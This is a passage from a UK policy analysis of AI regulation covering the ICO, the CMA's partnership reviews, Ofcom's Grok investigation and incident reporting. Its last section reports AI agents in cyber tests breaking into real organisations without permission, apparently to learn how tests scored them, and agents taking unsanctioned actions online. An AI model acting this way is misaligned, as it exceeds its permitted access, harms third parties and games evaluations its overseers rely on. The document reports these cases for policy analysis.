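In the ICO's summary of the consultation, civil society groups argued that a developer that can't uphold people's rights is breaking the law and should retrain its model on lawful data. They accepted that new technology may require new ways of upholding those rights, but did not accept unproven ones. Developers said that retraining was impractical, and that corrections and deletions should be made in the finished product, mostly through filters. One large developer wanted deployers to be mainly responsible for handling people's requests.

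The ICO agreed with the critics that AI has no exemption from data protection law and that filters do not erase personal data. In October 2026 it warned that a model's complexity is no excuse for breaking the law, but it announced commitments from the ten companies rather than fines or orders to retrain. It called its approach "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Biometric Update was sceptical in *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*, asking what happens when a very large company ignores the law.

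The critics are right to complain about the pace. The ICO told developers in December 2024 to improve their transparency significantly, and found much the same faults in 2026. But an order to retrain would probably have led to years of appeals, like Clearview's, and would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model. Supervision at least brought changes from ten companies, including DeepSeek, within about two years. It works less well as public accountability, because the ICO's announcement describes the changes for all ten companies together. The councillor can read a developer's new privacy notice but can't tell from the announcement what that company promised about erasure.

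Asking the government to examine the law's limits may not settle the argument. Developers would like Parliament to accept what current technology can and can't do, while their critics would see that as rewarding companies for building models from which personal data can't be removed.

### A code of practice still to come

At the end of September 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the Information Commissioner's single-person office with a body run by a board. The Act also loosened the rules on decisions that a computer makes alone. According to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026*, since 5 February 2026 the general ban on using personal data for significant automated decisions has covered only those based wholly or partly on special category data. Organisations can rely on legitimate interests for the rest. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that they must tell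 people about such decisions and let them object, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

These changes concern decisions about people, so they don't make scraping lawful, but they may cause problems for deployers of foundation models. If a letting agent's software rejected the councillor as a tenant, the agent would need to know whether the model had used the neighbour's post about her depression, and probably couldn't find out.

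While the Act was going through Parliament, the government promised to require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reported in March that ministers were still drafting the necessary regulations, and in October the code was still "forthcoming". In January the ICO (2026) had told the government that the code would make Britain the "destination of choice for AI developers" that want to test ideas. That aim fits awkwardly with the ICO's job of policing the same developers, although clear rules would also help the people whose data they use.

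Guidance on AI agents is at a similar stage. The ICO set out its early thinking in a January 2026 report, and in May the ICO (2026) promised the government that it would produce guidance on agents as part of its 2026/27 work programme. It opened a call for evidence on 8 October, which ran until 20 November and covered security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and lawfulness, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026). It had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and uses of agents, so its oversight extends to the government's own testers. The replies to the call for evidence will inform both the guidance and the code, so firms that build agents will probably have to rely on the ICO's existing guidance until some time in 2027.

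## Competition and partnerships among foundation model developers

The ICO questioned developers about models they had already trained, but the CMA, which enforces competition and consumer law, tried to act earlier. In May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, it began reviewing foundation models while there was little evidence that anyone had harmed competition.

### The review of 2023 and 2024

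The CMA heard from more than 70 interested parties for *AI Foundation Models*, its report of 18 September 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK CMA publishes initial report on regulation of AI* (2023). It looked at how companies develop the models, how other companies build products on them, and what consumers experience. It counted about 160 models, some from newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report*. The CMA also proposed seven voluntary principles for the industry, which Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick?* lists.

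Seven months later, the CMA was more worried, saying in an update of 11 April 2024, also called *AI Foundation Models* (2024), that the sector was developing "in ways that risk negative market outcomes". It named three connected risks, which are easiest to see through the example of a small British company that wants to train its own model to write hospital letters.

Foundation model developers need chips, data and specialists. Advanced AI chips were scarce, so most developers rented computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also build or back competing models and could restrict access to protect them. Specialists were expensive, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cited reports that OpenAI had offered Google's researchers up to $10 million a year.

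A company with a good model still has to reach customers. Hospital staff may already have Microsoft's Copilot inside Word and see no reason to look elsewhere. The CMA worried that the companies behind phones, search engines and office software could steer people towards their own AI by pre-installing or bundling it. The more people use that AI, the more data its owner may have for improving it.

A developer that lacks computing power and customers can get both from a large partner, in return for exclusive rights or a say in its decisions. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia, though the count alone doesn't show harm because it includes many kinds of deal. The CMA accepted that such deals can be essential to independent developers but feared that large companies would use them to neutralise future competitors.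 It also suspected that some companies had structured deals to avoid merger rules. It was most concerned about deals in which the partner already controlled an important input or market, the model was highly capable, and one side gained influence over the other's decisions.

The final list has six principles:

- Access: developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restriction.
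- Diversity: a range of models and business models survives.
- Choice: customers can decide how to use models and switch between them.
- Fair dealing: companies do not use bundling or favour their own products to shut out competitors.
- Transparency: customers have enough information about benefits and risks.
- Accountability: each company in the chain takes responsibility for what it controls.

The CMA also argued that diversity makes the economy more resilient. Financial regulators have a similar concern about banks that rely on the same few suppliers. Competition can push developers to release models quickly, but the safety of those releases is not directly within the CMA's remit.

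### When a partnership counts as a merger

The principles are voluntary, but merger law is binding. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal only if the deal brings two businesses under common ownership or control and is large and recent enough.

Control has three levels. *Material influence* is the ability to affect a company's commercial strategy significantly, for example by vetoing its plans. *De facto control* is the ability to decide that strategy in practice. A *controlling interest* is full legal control. A company can gain material influence through a small shareholding, or because the other company depends on it for something vital. Moving from a lower level to a higher one counts as a new merger.

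For size, a deal has to meet one of three tests, whose figures took effect on 1 January 2025:

- The company being acquired has a UK turnover above £100 million.
- The two companies together supply or buy at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK, the deal increases that share, and at least one of them has a UK turnover above £10 million.
- One company has at least a 33% share and a UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection with the UK.

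The new 33% test can apply even when the companies sell different products. That makes it useful for AI, where cloud companies often invest in developers whose products differ from their own.

The CMA normally has four months to act from the completion of the deal or from when the main facts became public, whichever is later. It considers whether a deal could substantially reduce competition only if the deal passes all these tests.

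### Microsoft and OpenAI, step by step

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, and OpenAI announced his return four days after dismissing him. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December because it suspected that Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it (CMA, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

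The CMA first had to establish how much influence Microsoft already had over OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK, and it was now years too late to investigate the influence gained in 2019. When Microsoft briefed officials again in February 2023 about a further $10 billion investment, they took no action because they thought its level of influence had not changed. The partnership could therefore count as a merger only if Microsoft had gained de facto control.

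The CMA then examined three possible sources of control:

- **Investment and governance.** Microsoft was the largest investor but could not appoint a director. It had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement of Altman's dismissal. Its support may have been necessary for his return, but a large majority of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. OpenAI later raised money from other investors too, which made it less dependent on Microsoft.
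- **Computing power.** Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, which limited OpenAI's work with some customers that used other clouds. In January 2025 the companies loosened the arrangement. OpenAI could now get some capacity elsewhere, although Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models.
- **Intellectual property.** Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. However, OpenAI later reached a deal with Apple and sold a version of ChatGPT to Microsoft's own business customers.

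The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not decide its strategy. There had been no change of control, so on 5 March 2025 the CMA announced that it had no power to review the partnership. It therefore did not assess whether the partnership met the size tests or harmed competition. The CMA withheld OpenAI's UK revenue from the published decision, but OpenAI's worldwide revenue was about $3.5 billion in 2024, so a UK share of roughly 4% would have passed the £100 million threshold.

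A bolder regulator might have decided differently, since the CMA admits that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and at this first stage it needed only to believe that a merger may have taken place. It also gave weight to the January 2025 changes, which the companies made while under investigation. Perhaps the investigation encouraged them to loosen their ties, but there is no public evidence either way.

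### One clearance in five reviews

The CMA reviewed four other AI deals under the same law.

| Deal | Decision | Did it count as a merger? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | No | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | Yes, and the CMA cleared it | The deal was unlikely to reduce competition substantially |
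| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share were too small |
| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft's influence had not become control |

When Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and other staff and made associated agreements with the company, the CMA treated this as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection. The case is a useful precedent because it shows that a large company can't be sure of avoiding review by hiring a developer's staff instead of buying its shares.

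Critics object that the CMA warned about partnerships in April 2024 and then stopped none of them. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a campaign group, said Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, replied that the OpenAI decision was only about jurisdiction and did not give the partnership a clean bill of health (ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*). His reply is fair, since four of the five deals fell outside merger law and the CMA never judged their effects on competition. For the companies, however, the practical result was the same as clearance, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) also described the OpenAI deal as cleared.

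The suspicion of political pressure comes from the timing. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, and in May they formally asked the CMA to give more weight to growth and investment. The OpenAI decision came between these events, one day after the inquiry's formal launch. The one-day gap is weak evidence of pressure, because officials had been collecting documents for more than a year beforehand. The other four decisions came before the change of chair and also favoured the companies. The legal obstacle in the OpenAI case dated from 2019, and the CMA had recognised it by early 2023.

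The growth instructions could still have mattered where the law left room for judgement, as it did on de facto control. They may matter more in future. In March 2025 the government promised to consult on making the tests for material influence and share of supply more predictable for companies. If it does so by narrowing them, the CMA will be able to review fewer partnerships of the kind it warned about. The 33% test, by contrast, widens the CMA's powers. Amazon easily meets the £350 million threshold and is one of the UK's largest cloud suppliers, so a deal like its investment in Anthropic might now be large enough to review, though the CMA would still have to show material influence.

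### Google's AI answers and Microsoft's Copilot

Since 2025 the CMA has also been able to address the risks it named by giving a company *strategic market status* in a particular digital activity, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, a position of strategic significance, and a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can then impose *conduct requirements*, which are rules written for it, without proving that the company broke the law.

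The Competition and Markets Authority designated Google as having strategic market status in general search in October 2025. Google handles more than 90% of UK searches, according to The Tech Portal's *UK orders Google to change AI search rules* (2026). The designation covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant.

On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed a requirement on Google about those AI answers. It lets publishers keep their pages out of the answers and still appear in ordinary results, which was hard to do before. Google must also link clearly to its sources and let publishers keep their content out of the *fine-tuning* of AI models, the extra training that adapts a model after its main training. It must publish compliance reports every six months in the first year (Mann, 2026, *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out*). Most of the duties apply after six months,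 in early December 2026, and the controls for individual pages after nine (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*).

Opting out of Google's AI search results gives a publisher bargaining power only if many others do the same or it has a story nobody else has. If ten websites report that a council is closing a swimming pool and one of them, a local newspaper, opts out, Google can still write its summary from the other nine, and the newspaper's link will probably appear further down the page. The requirement to let publishers opt out does not oblige Google to pay anyone. Even so, the News Media Association, which represents publishers, welcomed it as significant, and Google began testing a control for website owners on the same day (LBC's *Google must allow publishers to opt out of AI search results*).

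Two weeks later the CMA added rules on fair ranking and on sharing data with other services, according to Saran's *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (2026). In late October it was still analysing responses to a further proposal on user choice.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft with strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office and the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistants. More than a million British organisations use the software. Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) reports that the CMA did not expect AI to erode Microsoft's power over the next five years. A final decision is due by February 2027, and if the designation goes ahead, the CMA plans to examine whether other AI suppliers can compete with Copilot on equal terms (Society for Computers & Law's *CMA consults on designating Microsoft with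 SMS under DMCC Act*). The CMA could not review Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but designation would let it set rules on how Microsoft sells Copilot, which runs partly on OpenAI's models.

These powers address the critics' concerns better than the merger reviews do, but they came late. The publishers' rule was introduced three years after the CMA began its review, and it applies to only one company's search engine. The CMA has no similar rules for OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was far below the threshold for strategic market status, although it has grown quickly since.

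### Agents that shop for people

Consumer law has no size threshold, so the CMA can use it against any developer that sells to the public. In its 2024 update, the CMA objected to businesses that denied responsibility for their AI tools, citing an airline whose chatbot had given a passenger bad advice. Under its guidance on AI agents, published on 9 March 2026, a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). The CMA can now, without going to court first, fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, as Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains.

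That rule is mainly aimed at businesses that use agents to deal with customers. A personal agent, such as Meta's Muse, acts for the customer. Suppose a man asks his agent to renew his home insurance. One policy costs £200, and a similar one costs £230 and pays the agent's developer a £30 commission. If the agent recommends the more expensive policy and nobody mentions the commission, the developer has probably misled him. He is unlikely to find out, because he used the agent to avoid comparing prices himself. In their joint statement of October 2026, the CMA and the three other digital regulators told businesses to think about how to disclose such commercial interests.

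People already seem wary of letting AI buy things for them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. That caution gives the CMA some time, since agents can do less damage while people still make the purchases. However, a biased comparison can cost a shopper £30, for example, even if he places the order himself.

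After Meta amended Muse's terms, the CMA said it would keep reviewing how Meta presents the product and how it works in practice, and it expected similar products within months (CMA (2026)). Consumer law covers hidden commissions and unfair terms, but would be less useful if Muse openly favoured Meta's own services. Stopping that would probably require competition powers, and by June 2026 the CMA had opened strategic market status investigations only into Google, Apple and Microsoft.

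## Grok, sexual images and the limits of the Online Safety Act

The CMA has to find a merger or entrenched market power before it can use its strongest powers over AI companies. Ofcom can act on a chatbot only if the chatbot, or the service around it, is one of the types listed in the Online Safety Act 2023. In January 2026, after people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, Ofcom could investigate the social network where the images spread, but not the making of illegal images in Grok's stand-alone service.

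### From the first reports to the October update

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok, and Musk's social network X gives the chatbot an account that users can address in public posts. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* dates the first reports to late 2025. Users were giving Grok photographs of women, and in some cases children, and telling it to remove their clothes.

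The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because another AI model judged the ages. Pictures of people in minimal attire are also not necessarily illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

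Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked the image tool the previous weekend. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the images "disgusting" and said X must "get a grip", according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

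The ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is asking whether the companies used personal data lawfully when they developed and deployed Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if nobody shares the image made from it, so the ICO can examine the stand-alone service as well. Because of this investigation, xAI was not part of the commitments the ICO announced in October.

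In its latest update, on 14 October, Ofcom said that it had gathered and analysed extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. It had not sent X a provisional decision, and appears not to have done so by early December. Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, but it dropped that line of investigation after X changed its service.

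### Services, duties and penalties

The Act regulates services where users can see what other users post, search services, and services that publish pornography. The first two have the heavier duties. They must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and update the assessment before making a significant change to the service. They must take proportionate steps to keep out "priority" illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They must also remove any illegal content quickly once they know about it. Those that children are likely to use must protect children too. A service that only publishes pornography mainly has to check that its users are adults.

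Ofcom judges whether a company's systems are adequate and does not order it to remove particular posts (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require specific changes and fine a large company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

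### Three chatbots and one photograph

Suppose a man has a photograph of a colleague and asks three chatbots for a sexual image of her.

Grok's account on X is a chatbot that works inside a social network and posts its answers where other users can see them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that AI-generated content shared on such a network counts as user-generated content, just as if a person had made it. The network should therefore have assessed the risk of illegal sexual images before it added the chatbot, and it must try to prevent them and quickly remove any that appear.

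The second chatbot searches the web before it answers, which makes it a search service. The search duties apply if it finds an existing illegal image of the colleague, but generally not if it makes a new one without searching, so the Act can cover some of its answers and not others.

The third is a companion app, a chatbot with an invented personality that talks privately to one person. The Act does not cover it if it doesn't connect users with each other, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't generate pornography, as Ofcom confirmed on 3 February. If it can generate pornography, its provider has to check users' ages. That keeps children from seeing the image, but the man in the example is an adult and will pass the check. An app could come under the fuller duties if it let users share images or the characters they design.

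| Chatbot | Treatment under the Act | Protection for the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a social network | User-to-user service | The network must assess the risk, try to prevent the image and remove it |
| Searches the web | Search service | Duties cover images it finds, but generally not images it makes |
| Companion app that can make pornography | Pornography rules | None, because the provider only has to check users' ages |
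| Companion app that can't | Outside the Act | None, unless someone shares the image on a regulated service |

Ofcom's early enforcement shows the same limit. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) reports that by January Ofcom had fined an AI "nudification" site, which turns ordinary photographs into nude ones. The fine was for the site's lack of robust age checks and did not concern the people in the photographs.

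For this reason, Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in stand-alone Grok, but it persuaded SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, to restrict the service. The company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing or making pornographic images with stand-alone Grok, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom is monitoring these restrictions, but its power to enforce them is limited. Ofcom might use the pornography rules if the age restrictions failed, but not if the app resumed making images of adults without their consent.

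### New offences and an unused power

When the images spread in December 2025, it was already illegal to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, including an AI-generated one. Making one was not yet an offence because ministers had not brought into force the offence Parliament had created in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) notes that critics accused the government of acting too slowly. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create such an image without consent or to ask for one.

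The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, went further by requiring social networks and search services to deal with an intimate image within 48 hours of a report (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026). Creating or requesting one also becomes a priority offence, so regulated services will have to try to prevent these images as well as remove them.

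Since 29 June, the Act has also made it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Under section 99, the test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant supplied the tool for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. The offence would clearly cover an app that advertises undressing people. A general image generator such as Grok is a harder case, because most people use it for other things. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that an American developer supplied the tool in England or Wales.

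A separate offence covers AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse images. It was still not in force in late August.

None of these offences gives Ofcom authority over the companion app. On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers do this through regulations. The regulations can impose the existing duties on any internet service that can generate AI content, including one based abroad, and let Ofcom demand information from it and fine it. Under such regulations, the man's companion app would have to assess the risk of illegal images and try to prevent them.

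The power has been in force since 29 April, but no draft regulations appear to have reached Parliament by early December. If ministers have laid none by 31 December, they must report on their progress by that date. The power covers only illegal content and the use of AI for priority offences. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that this leaves out dangerous but legal answers, such as some material that encourages self-harm. Another law passed on the same day lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services, which may partly solve that problem.

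### What people knew beforehand

The Act relies on companies to spot new risks first. X had to update its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, and Ofcom is examining whether it did so. Ofcom has not described what X's assessment contained. The best public evidence comes from the EU, where X has to produce similar reports. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that in one of them X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X wrote those reports under a different law, so they don't prove that it broke the Online Safety Act. They suggest that a company can leave a chatbot out of a self-assessment for years before anyone makes it explain the omission.

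Officials had noticed the legal problem well before December. Ofcom wrote an open letter to online services about generative AI and chatbots in November 2024 (Lewis Silkin, 2024, *Update on latest developments in online safety*). In May 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England called for a ban on AI tools that can make nude images of children. In the Lords, Viscount Colville thanked a fellow peer for raising a problem with the Act that he had missed and feared the regulator might have missed too. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs on 3 December that chatbots might need new legislation (Hersey, 2025, *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers*). Ofcom published its guidance on which chatbots the Act covers on 18 December, a week before the AI Forensics sample began.

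These warnings were about the law, or about nudification tools in general. There seems to be no public record of a government body identifying Grok's image tool as a danger before users did. CAIRF may have listed AI-made sexual images as a risk on its unpublished register. A warning would have helped only if someone could act on it. For the part of the problem on X, Ofcom could have asked to see the company's risk assessment.

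### Ten days for X, nine months for Ofcom

| Date in 2026 | Days after Ofcom contacted X | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 7 | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| 15 January | 10 | X's limits on the Grok account are public |
| 3 February | 29 | The ICO opens its investigation |
| 6 February | 32 | Creating or requesting an intimate image becomes a crime |
| 29 April | 114 | Ministers gain the power to bring chatbots under the Act |
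| 29 June | 175 | Supplying a tool for making intimate images becomes a crime |
| 14 October | 282 | Ofcom reports that it has yet to reach a view |

X acted much faster than any regulator because a company can change its own software without consulting anyone. It is unclear what made X act, because Ofcom's letter, the threat of sanctions, the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia and the bad publicity all came within about ten days.

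The quick response did not fully fix the problem. X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Protection therefore depended on each country's law, and creating the images remained legal in Britain for another three weeks. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

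Ofcom is slow partly because its decision has to be able to survive an appeal. It must gather evidence, send X a provisional decision if it suspects a breach, and consider the reply. While gathering evidence, it also found the fault in X's age checks, which X's January announcement had not addressed. But a company that can add a risky feature in a day and wait a year for a ruling has little reason to fear the ruling when deciding whether to launch.

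Ofcom may get information more quickly in future. On 30 October a court rejected challenges by X, Meta and TikTok to notices demanding information. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that Ofcom can decide what it needs as long as it decides rationally. It can send notices to anyone it believes holds the information, so a developer not covered by the Act might have to answer questions about a chatbot on a network that is. Ofcom has also begun to look at launches sooner, and in October it opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a disappearing-content feature, before releasing it.

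### Objections from free speech and innovation

Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. Daisy Dixon, whom people had repeatedly undressed in images using Grok, replied that this "just deflects from the issue at hand", which she described as systematic violence against women and girls (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). Her argument is stronger, because a fake nude of a private person adds nothing to public debate and sharing one was already a crime before the dispute over Grok.

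The objection is stronger against some of the remedies. About 6% of the images in the AI Forensics sample showed public figures, roughly a third of them political. Some may have been crude but legal satire, and a filter that blocks every real person in a bikini will block those too. SpaceXAI adopted its filter after talks, not under an order, so users have no formal decision to challenge in court. The 48-hour rule could also lead networks to remove legal images, because a network that is unsure about a report risks a penalty if it keeps the image but very little if it removes it.

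Blocking all of X in Britain would be much harder to justify. Ofcom says that the law sets a high bar for such orders and that they affect freedom of expression. In *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say they think proportionality and free speech have become less prominent in the debate as ministers concentrate on protecting children. They also complain that the rules are rushed and constantly changing. One recent change is that, since 30 September, Ofcom has expected platforms to use *hash matching*, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known intimate images. This can stop an image from circulating again, but it cannot detect a newly generated image, which has no fingerprint on file.

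Developers worry about how much the new power could cover. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of its content, so a recipe website with a chatbot would qualify. The power is also unusually wide because ministers can use it to amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act. They must put the regulations before Parliament in draft, but MPs can normally only accept or reject the draft, not amend it. The main safeguards for small firms are that the duties would concern only illegal content and crime, and that ministers can exempt particular kinds of service. How much these safeguards protect small firms will depend on the regulations, which have not yet been published.

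When the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in early December, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules. The same question applies to X in Britain, because the Online Safety Act already covered the platform when the images spread. Better enforcement would not help with the companion app, because Ofcom has no rule to enforce.

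## AI agents that broke into real systems, and the reporting of incidents

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, often only the organisation it entered and the company running the agent can find out, and sometimes neither notices for months. By contrast, anyone on X could see the images made with Grok, so Ofcom did not have to wait for the company to report them. In the second half of 2026, two developers and AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations without permission. British law gave the government no general right to be told about these cases.

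### Four disclosures

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. ITPro reports that the agents gained access to its production database, the live database that runs the service. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

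METR's own investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scoring them. Nobody had told them to attack, so there was no criminal to catch or deter.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest test took place in April, so that breach took at least three months to become public (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

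An OpenAI agent also got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it months later. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the case "took months to be detected and disclosed". He did not say how much of the delay came before detection, which matters because a reporting deadline shortens only the time between detection and disclosure.

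In August, AISI found that agents in its own tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8% of runs (exact 95% interval roughly 4% to 15%). At that rate, 20 such runs would have about an 82% chance of producing at least one incident. AISI's tests were designed to elicit dangerous behaviour, so an ordinary office agent would probably misbehave much less often, though an office would also run its agents far more than 20 times.

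| Case | Who found it | How long it took | Did a UK body have a right to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 3 days after the attack ended to disclose it, 7 to trace it | Perhaps the ICO, if the breach put the data of people in the UK at risk |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it | At least 3 months for the oldest case | The same, or a sector regulator if a victim ran an essential UK service |
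| OpenAI's agent and the Australian portal | OpenAI's agent was the intruder; Canberra learned later | Months | Almost certainly not |
| AISI's own tests | AISI | The government knew when AISI did | No regulator had a general right |

### Who must report today

Two British laws set most of the requirements for reporting these incidents. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital service providers, as a minister told the Lords in July 2026 in a debate republished by Westminster Brief. An operator must tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning about an incident that significantly affects its service. The regulations define an incident as an event with an *actual* adverse effect on the security of its systems, so an attack that fails doesn't count.

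Under the UK GDPR, a controller has 72 hours to tell the ICO about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

Neither law requires the victim to establish whether an AI agent carried out the attack. Some industries, such as finance, have further rules. But a British furniture maker has no regulator to report to if an intruder takes only its designs.

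### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the NIS Regulations, in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). In committee debate in February 2026, Conservative MP Ben Spencer said the bill would cover new kinds of service, let regulators designate critical suppliers, expand incident reporting and give regulators more power to gather information (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Ministers could also issue directions on national security grounds.

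The change to reporting would widen the definition of an incident to include events capable of having an adverse effect. The duty to report would extend to incidents likely to have a significant impact, even if the harm hasn't happened yet. The operator would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, with copies to the NCSC.

AI agents came into the Bill late. On 12 October 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how to identify and report *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. He also wanted "loss of control risks" to be better understood and protected against. On the same day, the Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread more widely than the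 emergencies governments usually plan for.

A week later the government tabled its clause for gathering information on AI incidents, which depends on a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller, a security executive, reports that when Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example of an incident it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also argues that the clause might not cover a company that never monitored its agent, because a company can't lose oversight it never had. This reading may be too literal, but a company's lawyers would try that kind of argument.

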